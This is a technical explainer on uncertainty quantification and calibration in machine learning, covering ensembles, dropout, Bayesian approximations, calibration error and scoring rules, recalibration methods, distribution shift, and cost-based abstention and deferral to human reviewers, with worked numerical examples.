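In a deep ensemble, developers train the same architecture several times on the same data, each time from different random starting weights. They then run each new input through all the networks and average the probabilities. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, explain that this works because networks with different starting weights settle on different solutions. These solutions tend to agree where the training data determine the answer and may disagree elsewhere. Developers commonly use five networks, and adding more brings diminishing returns. Five networks need five times the training, memory and computation of one.

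For regression, each network *m* outputs a mean μₘ and a variance σₘ². The ensemble's variance is the average of the σₘ² (aleatoric) plus the variance of the μₘ (epistemic). If two networks predict stays of 4 and 8 days, each with a variance of 1, the ensemble's variance is 1 + 4 = 5. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) uses a simpler version with ten networks that each output a prediction but no variance. The reported band extends two standard deviations either side of the average prediction, so it reflects disagreement between the networks but not noise in the data.

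### Cheaper approximations

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random fraction of a network's hidden units at each step. Monte Carlo dropout keeps it on at prediction time. The developer runs the same input through the network perhaps 30 times, with different units off each time, and treats the outputs like those of an ensemble, using their spread to estimate uncertainty. This needs only one training run, but 30 passes per prediction. The networks sampled this way share most of their weights and give highly correlated answers, so the method tends to underestimate uncertainty far from the training data. The spread also depends on the dropout rate, which developers may have chosen for other reasons.

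Bayesian methods start from a probability distribution over the network's weights *w* given the training data *D*, called the posterior. The prediction averages over it:

p(*y*|*x*, *D*) = ∫ p(*y*|*x*, *w*) p(*w*|*D*) d*w*.

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a large network. The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a Gaussian centred on the trained weights. The curvature of the training loss sets the Gaussian's width, so a weight that can change a lot without raising the loss gets a large variance. Developers can apply this method to a model that is already trained, but they usually apply it only to the last layer because the full curvature matrix is very large. Variational inference instead learns a mean and a variance for every weight during training, which doubles the number of parameters.

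Gillis and Trappenberg criticize last-layer methods for ignoring uncertainty about the features computed by earlier layers. Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?*, tested how much this matters, using a linear approximation of the network around its trained weights. On a small language model that classified film reviews, the variance of the sampled predictions separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.842 when they varied all the layers and 0.823 when they varied only the last, a difference within the variation between runs. The last-layer version took 0.26 hours instead of 2.55 and used 21 GB of memory instead of 71. On image tasks neither version was consistently better, and deep ensembles did best wherever it was feasible to run them. Both versions stay close to a single trained network, so they miss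 the different solutions that an ensemble finds.

### Splitting the uncertainty in two

An ensemble's predictions can also indicate what kind of uncertainty is present. Let *p*ₘ(*y*) be the probability that member *m* assigns to class *y*, and *p̄*(*y*) the average over all *M* members. The entropy of a prediction, in bits, is H(*p*) = −Σ_y *p*(*y*) log₂ *p*(*y*). It is 0 for a certain prediction and 1 for an even split between two classes. The total predictive entropy is H(*p̄*), and because *p̄* is an average,

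H(*p̄*) = −(1/*M*) Σₘ Σ_y *p*ₘ(*y*) log₂ *p̄*(*y*).

Replacing log₂ *p̄*(*y*) with log₂ *p*ₘ(*y*) − log₂[*p*ₘ(*y*)/*p̄*(*y*)] gives

H(*p̄*) = (1/*M*) Σₘ H(*p*ₘ) + (1/*M*) Σₘ Σ_y *p*ₘ(*y*) log₂[*p*ₘ(*y*)/*p̄*(*y*)].

The first term is the expected entropy, which is the average uncertainty of the individual members. Researchers use it as the aleatoric part. They use the second term, the mutual information between the label and the choice of member, as the epistemic part. It is zero when all members make the same prediction and positive otherwise. The same formula works for dropout passes and for weights sampled from a posterior.

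Suppose two members each estimate the probability that a patient needs intensive care:

| Member 1 | Member 2 | Average | Total entropy | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.47 bits | 0.47 | 0 |

The first two patients get the same averaged probability, so a confidence score alone can't distinguish them. For the first patient, the members have learned contradictory rules, and more training cases might show which is right. For the second, the members all give similarly uncertain predictions, which suggests that the record doesn't contain enough information, so a new measurement or a doctor's judgement would be more useful.

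### Why the two parts are hard to separate

In practice, estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty mostly rise and fall together. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) split the uncertainty estimates of twelve methods into these two parts on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The rank correlation between the parts was between 0.78 and 0.99. Some of this correlation is real, because ambiguous images are also rarer in the training data, but the paper estimates that this accounts for at most 0.45.

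Part of the problem comes from the formula itself. Suppose one member gives a class 100% and the other gives it 90%. The total is 0.29 bits, of which 0.23 counts as aleatoric and only 0.05 as epistemic, even though one member's prediction has no uncertainty. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) proves for two classes that no other pair of predictions with the same total would have a smaller aleatoric part. When a small ensemble is confident, the formula therefore forces the epistemic part to be smaller than the aleatoric part, though adding members loosens this constraint. Larger networks are usually more confident, and in the paper's experiments the epistemic share of the total fell to about 20% for the largest networks.

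Mutual information is also not at its highest under complete ignorance, which *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) lists among its known defects. If an ensemble's members were spread evenly over every probability from 0 to 1, the epistemic part would be only 0.28 bits, about half the figure for the two members at 0.9 and 0.1. The split is still a reasonable hint about what to do next, but a low epistemic figure is weak evidence that the model has seen enough data.

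### When the members share a mistake

The third row of the table is the dangerous one, because if both members are wrong about that patient, their predictions give no sign of it. Members are likely to share an error like this when they have learned from the same flawed data. Five networks trained on the first hospital's X-rays would probably all learn to rely on the marker in the corner of the film. At the second hospital they would then be wrong about the same patients, often confidently.

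*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) divides the variance of predictions into a component from the choice of training data and a component from randomness in training. An ensemble whose members differ only in their random seeds varies the training randomness but not the data. Training each member on a different random sample of the records would vary both, but it still wouldn't add patients from a hospital that isn't in the data. The members also share an architecture, so they tend to extrapolate in similar ways. Ordinary training doesn't reward them for disagreeing where data are missing, and *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) includes a theorem that such training destroys an ensemble's epistemic signal.

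Sharing weights makes ensemble members even more alike. BatchEnsemble, for example, builds each member by slightly adjusting one common set of weights, and Gillis and Trappenberg report that the members make nearly identical predictions and detect unfamiliar inputs poorly. Researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory also found that, for regressors, low epistemic uncertainty does not always mean low risk. Their PAGER framework adds a second score, which measures inconsistency with the training data, and it outperformed methods that use epistemic uncertainty alone.

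### A second model that predicts errors

A developer who can't change or retrain a classifier can train another model to predict when it will be wrong. *Detecting and Mitigating Test-time Failure Risks via Model-agnostic Uncertainty Learning* (2021) describes one such system, Risk Advisor. It runs the classifier on the classifier's own training data, records whether each prediction is right or wrong, and fits ten boosted-tree models to predict those outcomes from the inputs. For a new input, it averages the ten models' error probabilities and splits the entropy of that average as above. The risk score is the sum of the average error probability and both parts of the entropy.

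The researchers compared this risk score with each classifier's own confidence score on 27 combinations of dataset and classifier. The risk score was better at picking out wrong predictions, as measured by AUROC, in 23 combinations, equal in three and worse in one. The gains were largest for random forests, which average many decision trees. For a random forest on US census data, the AUROC rose from 0.75 to 0.87. The gains for the three image networks were 0.02, 0.02 and zero, possibly because a network that gets nearly all its training cases right leaves few errors to learn from.

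However, the score can be higher for an input that is less likely to be misclassified. The two parts add up to the entropy of the averaged error probability, so the score depends only on that probability, and it peaks at 67%. An input certain to be misclassified would score 1, while one with a 50% chance of error would score 1.5. Ranking inputs by the error probability itself avoids this problem.

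Risk Advisor is also meant to distinguish sources of failure, and the researchers built three artificial datasets to test this. In one, a straight-line classifier faced classes arranged in concentric circles, and the predicted error probability was high where the classifier failed. In another, test points came from a region absent from the training data, and the epistemic part was high there. In the third, noise made the classes overlap, and the aleatoric part was high along the boundary. The researchers judged all three results from heat maps. Because each dataset was built around one kind of failure, the test doesn't show that the scores can tell the kinds apart when they occur together.

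On real data, the researchers could check only the epistemic part, by testing whether it was higher for groups left out of training. The AUROC was 0.81 to 0.91 when they tested models trained on white wine with red wine, but 0.48 to 0.57 when they tested models trained on men's census records with women's. The epistemic part did help in choosing new training cases. A heart-disease model trained on US patients improved from 60% to 90% accuracy on foreign patients after the researchers added the 20% of a reserve set with the highest epistemic uncertainty to its training data. With other ways of choosing cases, accuracy stayed at around 70% even after they added 40% of the reserve set.

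### Rejecting uncertain predictions in computer systems

An uncertainty score is useful only if acting on it improves the outcome. *When Machine Learning Isn't Sure* (Gohil, Stojkovic et al., 2026) tested this in three systems that replace a prediction with a fallback when its uncertainty exceeds a threshold.

The first predicts how much memory bandwidth a Google server will use. Six ordinary models had average errors of 6.6% to 8.5% on the four server types in their training data, but 56% to 94% on a new type called Amber. A Bayesian neural network was no more accurate on the familiar types, with an error of 8.7%, and its error on Amber was 47.7%. But its average uncertainty rose from 1.2 GB/s on the familiar types to 15.6 GB/s on Amber, so engineers could send high-uncertainty cases to a slow simulator. When the researchers trained the network on only two server types, it also gave low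 uncertainty for two unseen types that resembled them, and its errors on those were only about 12%. These results are averages over a handful of server types, so they show that the uncertainty estimate can flag an unfamiliar server type, but not that it can rank individual predictions.

The second system allocates processors to the parts of a social-network application. Once the load exceeded the levels in its training data, the existing model's rate of missed service targets rose from 5% at 200 users to over 22% at 450. Switching to a simple rule based on processor use when a Bayesian network was uncertain reduced missed targets by 4–16%, but it required replacing the existing model and used 760 MB of memory. Using conformal prediction, which builds an interval from a model's past errors, to decide when to switch reduced them by 2–11% and kept the existing model. A more cautious rule with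 no learned model missed the fewest targets but allocated up to three times as much processor capacity.

In the third, a model predicts whether a request to a storage drive will be slow. The Bayesian network took 238 microseconds per request, longer than a typical request takes, so Gohil and colleagues instead measured how far each input was from the average of the training data, which took 7 microseconds. They sent the requests farthest from that average, about 5% of the total, to two drives at once and used whichever answered first. This reduced the average delay by 12% and the delay at the 99.9th percentile by 56%. The baselines included duplicating every request but not duplicating a random 5%, so some of the gain may come from the duplication and not from using distance to choose which requests to duplicate.

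### Choosing a method

Gillis and Trappenberg compare the main methods on cost and quality. In their ratings, "low" means close to or below the top softmax probability, "medium" means clearly better than it, and "high" means comparable to deep ensembles:

| Method | Training cost | Cost per prediction | Detecting OOD inputs | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble of *M* networks | *M* times | *M* times | High | High |
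| Dropout with *S* passes | Same | *S* times | Medium | Medium |
| Last-layer Laplace | One step after training | About the same | Low | Medium |

The ratings are only rough because they combine studies with different datasets and architectures. They also don't cover how well each method identifies wrong predictions. Mucsányi and colleagues tested this on ImageNet and found that most methods, including ensembles and dropout, were within 0.014 AUROC of the plain softmax score. The two exceptions had made the classifier less accurate. Even when the researchers corrupted the images enough to push accuracy below 25%, the scores ranked errors almost as well as before. On the smaller CIFAR-10 dataset, the scores ranked errors less well as accuracy fell, and the order of the methods differed substantially from ImageNet on nine of thirteen tasks. A published ranking of methods is therefore a poor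 substitute for testing them on the developer's own data.

The evidence suggests starting with the top softmax probability and paying for something else only if it does better on labelled cases that resemble those in deployment. Which alternative to try depends on what the developer can change:

- If training the model several times is affordable and the inputs are likely to shift, try an ensemble of five networks.
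- If there is one trained network and its weights are available, try a last-layer approximation, or dropout if the network already has dropout layers and there is time for repeated passes.
- If only the inputs and predictions are available, train an error predictor, preferably on labelled cases that the classifier didn't train on. Gohil and colleagues recommend conformal prediction for models that developers can't modify.
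- If the decision must take microseconds, measure the distance from the training data, and set the threshold by experiment, because the distance has no natural unit.

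## Checking and correcting stated probabilities

When a decision depends on a risk threshold, the stated probabilities have to be accurate as well as correctly ranked. Developers check them on labelled test data, and the same check works for any stated probability, including one that a language model gives in words.

### The reliability table

Suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions on held-out cases, half with a stated probability of 90% and half with 60%. A reliability table groups the predictions by stated probability and compares each group with its outcomes:

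| Stated probability | Predictions | Right | Observed accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 500 | 400 | 80% | 10 points |
| 60% | 500 | 300 | 60% | 0 points |

A reliability diagram plots observed accuracy against stated probability. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, apart from sampling error in the observed accuracies. With 500 predictions, an observed accuracy of 80% has a 95% margin of error of about 3.5 points, so a ten-point gap between it and the stated probability is unlikely to be due to chance. With 20 predictions, the margin would be about 18 points, and the same gap could be due to chance.

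Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the table into one number by averaging the gaps, weighted by group size:

ECE = Σₘ (*n*ₘ/*n*) |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|.

Here it is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05. Real models rarely give exactly the same probability twice, so analysts first sort the predictions into bins, often 15 of equal width.

### Scores that make honesty the best policy

Like the other calibration measures described earlier, ECE can improve when a forecaster discards information. Stating the overall accuracy of 70% for all 1,000 predictions would reduce ECE to zero. A proper scoring rule prevents this kind of gaming because its expected penalty is lowest when the forecaster states the true probability.

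The Brier score is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. If the true probability is *q*, the expected penalty for stating *p* is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

Only the first term depends on *p*, and it is zero when *p* = *q*. The absolute error |*p* − *y*| is not proper. When the true probability is 80%, stating 80% gives an average error of 0.32, and exaggerating to 100% lowers it to 0.20.

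The log score is −ln of the probability given to what actually happened. Its expected value, −*q* ln *p* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*), is also lowest at *p* = *q*. It penalizes confident errors much more severely than the Brier score does, and becomes infinite if even one event happens that the model gave 0%. The Brier score can instead be too lenient about rare events. Giving 0.1% to an event that happens 1% of the time raises the expected Brier score by less than 0.0001, which is a problem if the event is a fatal complication.

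Proper scores can also measure the loss from acting on stated probabilities. In *ECUASn* (Estienne, Ernst and colleagues, 2026), a user picks the option with the lowest expected loss according to those probabilities, and the score is the loss that results. No other probabilities lead to a lower average loss than the true ones, so every score built this way is proper. Measures that depend only on ranking, like AUROC, are not proper.

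The Brier score splits into three parts. Let *p*ₖ be the stated probability in group *k*, *a*ₖ its observed accuracy and *a* the overall accuracy. Then

Brier = Σₖ (*n*ₖ/*n*)(*p*ₖ − *a*ₖ)² − Σₖ (*n*ₖ/*n*)(*a*ₖ − *a*)² + *a*(1 − *a*).

In the example this is 0.005 − 0.010 + 0.210 = 0.205. The first part is the calibration error. The second, called resolution, measures discrimination and lowers the score when the groups differ in accuracy. The third is irreducible in that it depends only on the outcomes, though a model with better information could offset it with higher resolution. Correcting the 90% to 80% would lower the score to 0.200. Stating 70% for everything would raise it to 0.210, even though ECE would be zero.

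The split is exact here because every prediction in a group has the same stated probability. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) notes that when probabilities vary within a bin, the split is exact only for a rounded model that replaces each probability with its bin's average.

### Why ECE depends on the bins

Wide bins hide errors. If the 60% predictions in the example had been right 70% of the time, a single bin holding all 1,000 predictions would have an average stated probability and an accuracy of 75%. ECE would be zero with that one bin but 0.10 with two. In *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) prove that with unlimited data, binning never makes the calibration error look larger than it is. On ImageNet, they measured an error of about 0.02 for a recalibrated classifier with 15 bins, but at least twice that with finer bins.

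Narrow bins have the reverse problem, because chance produces gaps and ECE counts every gap as positive. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model's stated probabilities all lie near 70%, and 200 test cases are sorted into ten bins of 20. The accuracy in each bin will differ from 70% by about 8 points on average, so the expected ECE is about 0.08. With 2,000 cases it is still 0.026. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) reports the same bias in a million simulations of a perfectly calibrated image classifier, each with 200 predictions.

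The bias can lead developers to choose the wrong correction. Roelofs and colleagues compared three correction methods on ten image networks, using smooth curves fitted to the data to judge which was best for each network. Choosing by ECE gave the best method for only three networks, while choosing by their own estimator gave it for seven. Their estimator puts equal numbers of cases in each bin and adds bins for as long as accuracy keeps rising from each bin to the next. A debiased estimator, which subtracts the gap expected from chance, worked better for models that were already well calibrated.

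*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) estimates calibration error without bins. The method divides the test cases into five parts, fits a correction on four, and uses it to predict whether each stated probability in the fifth is too high or too low. It then averages the differences between stated probability and outcome, counting a difference as positive if it is in the predicted direction and negative otherwise. In the example, the correction would predict that 90% is too high, and those probabilities exceed the outcomes by 0.10 on average. The 60% group contributes nothing on average whichever direction the correction predicts, so the total is again 0.05.

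Because the fifth part played no role in the fitting, noise can't inflate the estimate on average, and the estimate tends to be too low instead. The researchers tested this on 176 real classifiers with simulated labels, so they knew the true error. Most estimators that fit and measured on the same cases were too high in 69% to 98% of runs, while the versions of V-ECE were too high in 13% to 34%. The method can also measure overconfidence and underconfidence separately, which a single ECE figure does not.

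*Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) chooses the reliability diagram's bins with isotonic regression, a method explained below, and adds bands that show how far a calibrated model's points would stray by chance. A developer who uses this diagram for diagnosis and the Brier or log score to compare models has little need for binned ECE.

### Temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression

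All three methods leave the trained model unchanged and fit a function that converts its stated probabilities into corrected ones. To fit the function, the developer needs labelled cases that the model did not train on, and then further cases to check the result.

Temperature scaling divides every logit by one number *T* before the softmax. The developer chooses the *T* that gives the best log score. A *T* above 1 makes the model less confident, and no positive *T* changes which class has the highest probability. With two classes, a probability of 90% corresponds to a logit difference of ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 and 80% to 1.39, so the temperature that turns 90% into 80% is about 1.585. No single *T* can correct both groups, because this temperature also turns the 60%, which was already correct, into about 56%. Fitting *T* to all 1,000 predictions gives a compromise of 1.54, which produces probabilities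 of 80.6% and 56.5% and an ECE of 0.02.

Platt scaling uses two parameters, *a* and *b*, to replace the logit *z* with *az* + *b*, then converts the result back into a probability. Setting *a* to 0.547 and *b* to 0.184 turns 90% into 80% and leaves 60% unchanged. The method suits models whose errors follow an S-shaped curve. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) reports this pattern for support vector machines and boosted trees.

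Isotonic regression assumes only that the chance of being right never falls as the stated probability rises. It sorts the cases by stated probability and merges neighbouring groups whenever their accuracies are in the wrong order. If equally large groups with stated probabilities of 50%, 60% and 70% are right 40%, 70% and 60% of the time, it merges the last two and assigns both 65%. The resulting step function can fit any rising curve, but merging creates ties between cases that the model had ranked.

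The number of labels needed depends on how many quantities the method estimates. Measuring an accuracy near 80% with a standard error of 2 points takes 400 labeled cases. A method that estimates each of ten bins separately needs that many in every bin, or 4,000 in all. Temperature and Platt scaling fit a single curve to all the labels, so several hundred can be enough. Kumar and colleagues show that reaching an error of ε takes a number of labels proportional to 1/ε² for a simple curve and *B*/ε² for separate estimates in *B* bins. The curve can reach that error only if it has roughly the right shape.

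Isotonic regression estimates each step from only the cases on that step, so it also needs far more labels, and it overfits most dangerously at the ends of the score range. If the 30 highest-scoring cases all happen to be right, every later case in that range gets a probability of 100%. With a true accuracy of 95%, all 30 would be right about one time in five. *Beyond ECE* (2026) measured how often boosted trees made wrong predictions with high confidence on 15 datasets. It rated 6 datasets as risky before correction, 11 after isotonic regression and 3 after Platt scaling.

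### What the comparisons found

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) made temperature scaling the standard correction. Small networks from the early 2000s were well calibrated, but newer, deeper ones were overconfident. Once a network classifies nearly all its training cases correctly, it can reduce its training loss further only by becoming more confident. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, this late phase of training lowered the test error from 29% to 27% but worsened the log score.

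A 110-layer network on that dataset had an ECE of 16.5%. Temperature scaling, fitted to 5,000 labelled images, reduced it to 1.3%, and isotonic regression to 5.0%. Matrix scaling, which mixes the logits of all classes and so has 10,100 numbers to fit, raised it to 25.5%.

These figures are ECEs, so they have the flaws described above. In *CalArena*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) instead judged corrections by how much they improved the Brier score in nearly 2,000 experiments on tabular and image data. A correction uses only the stated probabilities, so it can't add discrimination. Any improvement in a proper score must therefore come from better calibration, and any loss of discrimination counts against the method.

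By this standard, methods that fit smooth curves did best. On two-class problems, Platt scaling on logits and two close relatives performed best, while methods based on bins often reduced ECE but worsened the Brier score. With many classes, the best method was a version of matrix scaling that restrains its parameters according to the number of classes and labels, so many parameters are not harmful in themselves. The benefit depended heavily on the model and the task. Corrections consistently helped image networks, but for classical models on two-class tabular problems, no method reliably beat leaving the probabilities alone.

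The ranking has exceptions. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) tested tree-based models trained, with extra weight on the rarer class, to predict which customers will leave a phone company. Isotonic regression was best for four of five models, and temperature scaling failed. One likely reason is that such weighting pushes all the probabilities towards the rare class, and a temperature can only stretch or shrink logits, not shift them. A developer can fit two or three methods, score them and the uncorrected probabilities on fresh cases, and keep whichever gets the best Brier or log score.

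### Miscalibrated subgroups

Suppose that after a successful correction, the model states a probability of 80% for its predictions on 500 patients, and 400 of those predictions are right. The group could still consist of 400 ordinary patients, for whom the model is right 85% of the time, and 100 dialysis patients, for whom it is right 60% of the time. The reliability table would look perfect, but the 80% would badly mislead a doctor who relied on it for a dialysis patient. None of the methods above can fix this, because they treat all predictions with the same stated probability alike.

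The remedy is to make a separate table for each group and, if necessary, a separate correction. This requires many labeled examples. With 100 dialysis patients, the 60% has a margin of error of almost 10 percentage points either way. A stronger standard, multicalibration, requires calibration within every group in a chosen list, even when the groups overlap, but someone still has to decide which groups to list.

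Averages can also hide errors in the less likely classes. Kumar and colleagues describe a diagnosis that gives a 50% chance of a benign tumour, 10% of an aggressive cancer and 40% of other conditions. Most published checks cover only the most likely class, so they would never test the 10% figure, which may matter most to the patient. A separate reliability table for each class would test it.

### Labels on which people disagree

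Calibration assumes that each case has one correct label. When 60 of 100 annotators choose one answer and 40 another, datasets usually record only the majority's answer, and a model that gives it 100% looks perfect. In *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, Dogah (2026) measured the effect of recording only the majority's answer, using photographs with about 51 human labels each and pairs of sentences where 100 people had judged whether one follows from the other. For each of nine combinations of model and dataset, Dogah fitted one temperature to the majority labels and another to the full distribution of human answers, then used the Brier score to compare both with human answers on separate cases.

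The temperature fitted to majority labels did worse in all nine cases, by 0.002 to 0.134. The average gap was 0.003 for photographs and 0.079 for sentence pairs, and isotonic regression gave the same pattern. The other temperature was expected to do better because it had been fitted to the quantity being scored, so the main finding is the size of the gap. For the largest language model on one set of sentence pairs, the Brier score was 0.318 with majority labels and 0.265 with human distributions.

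Disagreement explains only part of the gap. The sentence pairs were chosen for being ambiguous, so they were probably harder than the cases used to fit the majority-label temperature. On the set with the largest gaps, the temperature fitted to human distributions also reduced one model's ECE against the majority labels, from 0.241 to 0.041, which suggests that the majority-label temperature was wrong for those cases. Keeping the individual annotations is still worthwhile, because if developers fit the temperature to every annotator's answer instead of the majority's, the log score is best when the model's probabilities match the full distribution.

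### Shift after the correction

Developers fit a correction to labels collected under particular conditions, and it may work poorly when those conditions change. In the classic demonstration, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) distorted CIFAR-10 images in 80 ways, such as blurring them. The median ECE was 0.127 without correction, 0.049 with a temperature fitted to clean images and 0.037 with an ensemble of ten networks. For the worst quarter of distortions, ECE was at least 0.180 even with the temperature. When the researchers randomly replaced some of the inputs in a task of predicting clicks on advertisements, a temperature fitted to the unaltered data raised the median ECE from 0.097 to 0.113.

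Bahi (2026), in *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?*, derives how large the error should be for graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a network partly from their neighbours. Let *h* be the share of links that join nodes of the same class. In a simplified two-class version, a model calibrated on a graph with share *h*ₛ moves to one with share *h*ₜ. A prediction with logit *t* has a stated probability of σ(*t*), where σ converts a logit into a probability, but is right with probability σ(κ*t*), where

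κ = (2*h*ₜ − 1)(1 + 4*h*ₛ(1 − *h*ₛ)ρ) / [(2*h*ₛ − 1)(1 + 4*h*ₜ(1 − *h*ₜ)ρ)]

and ρ is the strength of the signal in the node features relative to the noise. If *h* falls from 0.8 to 0.6 and ρ is 1, κ is 0.28, and predictions stated at 90% are right only 65% of the time. The ideal temperature is 1/κ, or about 3.6. If *h* rises to 0.9 instead, the same predictions are right 97% of the time, so the model becomes underconfident.

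Bahi then added noise to the features of five real graphs and measured ECE:

| Graph | No correction | Temperature from old labels | Temperature from new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| roman-empire | 0.145 | 0.206 | 0.022 |
| amazon-ratings | 0.085 | 0.075 | 0.024 |
| tolokers | 0.132 | 0.052 | 0.015 |
| minesweeper | 0.123 | 0.072 | 0.020 |
| questions | 0.024 | 0.006 | 0.007 |

The old temperature helped on four graphs and hurt on one, and there was no way to tell from the old data which one it would hurt. A temperature fitted to labels from the shifted graph worked on all five. Bahi's attempt to set the temperature without labels was unreliable. On amazon-ratings, it raised ECE to 0.432 because it relied on an estimated accuracy of 81% when the true accuracy was 38%.

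A single temperature worked here because the noise affected all nodes alike, but other shifts need a different correction. In the influenza winter described earlier, every patient's odds of needing intensive care rose by a factor of 2.25, which adds ln 2.25, or about 0.81, to every logit. Platt scaling can make this correction with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.81. Temperature scaling cannot, because it leaves a stated risk of 50% at 50% when the true risk is now 69%. If the hospital is confident that only the frequency of severe cases has changed, it can calculate *b* from the old and new rates without refitting the scaling.

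## Deciding when to abstain and how to build prediction sets

When a prediction's confidence score is low, the model can abstain and hand the case to a person. It can also return a prediction set, which is a set of labels or an interval that contains the true value with a chosen probability.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong answer costs 10, a human review costs 1 and a right answer costs nothing. If a prediction has probability *p* of being right, answering costs 10(1 − *p*) on average. That is no more than the cost of a review when 10(1 − *p*) ≤ 1, so the model should answer when *p* is at least 0.9. For an error cost *E* and a review cost *R*, the condition is

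*p* ≥ 1 − *R*/*E*.

This is Chow's rule, which goes back to a 1957 paper on character recognition. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version in which the review cost varies between cases, for example if reviews cost more at night.

If there are two classes and a review costs a fifth as much as an error, the model predicts "yes" above 80%, "no" below 20%, and abstains in between. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the prediction is the same whether the probability is 88% or 96%. The probabilities therefore need to be accurate only near the thresholds.

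Different errors often have different costs. Estienne and colleagues use a general rule in which the model finds the answer with the lowest expected cost, then abstains if a review would cost less. Suppose that in the invented hospital, missing a patient who needs intensive care costs 9, an unnecessary admission costs 1 and a review costs 0.5. For a patient with risk *p*, "no" has an expected cost of 9*p* and "yes" has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. The model should predict "no" below a risk of about 5.6%, predict "yes" above 50%, and send everyone else to a doctor. A review that cost more than 0.9 would never be worthwhile, because the expected cost of the better answer is highest at a risk of 10%, where both answers cost 0.9.

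### The curve of error against answer rate

Often nobody can quantify these costs. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of an autopilot that hands control back to the driver. Analysts can instead show decision-makers the available trade-offs. They sort the test cases by the model's confidence, lower the threshold step by step, and plot the error among the answered cases against the answer rate, the share of cases the model answers.

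The hospital model that was right for 920 of 1,000 patients has an error rate of 8% when it answers every case. If its confidence scores were random, the error rate would stay near 8% at every answer rate. If the scores ranked every right prediction above every wrong one, the model could answer 92% of cases without an error. In general, a model with overall accuracy *a* can reach an accuracy of at most min(1, *a*/*c*) at answer rate *c*.

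*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) traces the gap between real curves and this bound to several sources. The input may not determine the label, the model may be too simple for the task, the scores may be in the wrong order, the test set may be small, or the data may have shifted. Temperature scaling hardly changes the order of the scores, so improving that order requires new information, for example from an ensemble.

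Geifman and El-Yaniv measured the trade-off for a network that classified 93.5% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The last column below applies the costs from the first example, 10 for an error and 1 for a review, to their results:

| Target error | Answer rate | Error on answered images | Cost per 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78.6% | 0.9% | 28.7 |
| 2% | 84.7% | 1.5% | 28.0 |
| 3% | 89.7% | 2.6% | 33.7 |
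| 5% | 96.0% | 4.9% | 50.7 |
| No abstention | 100% | 6.5% | 64.6 |

Under these penalties, the 2% target has the lowest total of the five options. Raising the target to 3% means answering another 5% of the images, but the network gets about 20% of those wrong, and answering is worthwhile only when the error rate is below 10%.

Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it. Estienne and colleagues object that this area, like AUROC, does not measure whether the probabilities are accurate, which matters to anyone applying Chow's rule.

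### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

A threshold may look safe on test data only by luck. If the model answers 100 test cases above some threshold and gets them all right, its true error rate there could still be 3%, since a model with that error rate would get all 100 right about 5% of the time.

Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm allows for this. Suppose the model makes *k* errors on the *m* cases above a threshold. The algorithm finds the error rate *b* at which so few errors would have had only a small probability δ:

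Σⱼ₌₀ᵏ C(*m*, *j*) *b*ʲ(1 − *b*)ᵐ⁻ʲ = δ.

The true error rate exceeds the bound *b* with probability at most δ. To find the lowest threshold whose bound meets the target, the algorithm repeatedly halves the search range, which takes 13 steps for 5,000 cases. Each extra test raises the chance that a threshold passes by luck, so the algorithm divides δ by the number of steps.

The CIFAR-10 results above come from this algorithm with δ set to 0.001, and the error on fresh images was below the target every time. On ImageNet, a network with a guaranteed error of 2% still classified almost 60% of cases, though a classification counted as right if the true class was among the network's top five predictions. The guarantee holds only if future cases come from the same distribution as the labelled ones.

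### When the reviewer also makes mistakes

So far the cost of a review has been a fixed number, as if the reviewer were always right. Let *h* be the probability that the reviewer would get this particular case right. With the original costs, a review now costs 1 + 10(1 − *h*), so the model should answer when

*p* ≥ *h* − 0.1.

If the reviewer is right 95% of the time on cases like this one, the threshold falls from 90% to 85%. If the reviewer is right only 70% of the time, it falls to 60%.

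When reviews are free, a model should hand over a case whenever the reviewer is at least as likely to be right. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) extends this rule to several experts by comparing the model with whichever expert is most likely to be right about that case. Ambiguity alone therefore doesn't justify handing a case over. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) recommends handing over a case when the ambiguity favours the expert, because a review gains nothing if the case is equally hard for both.

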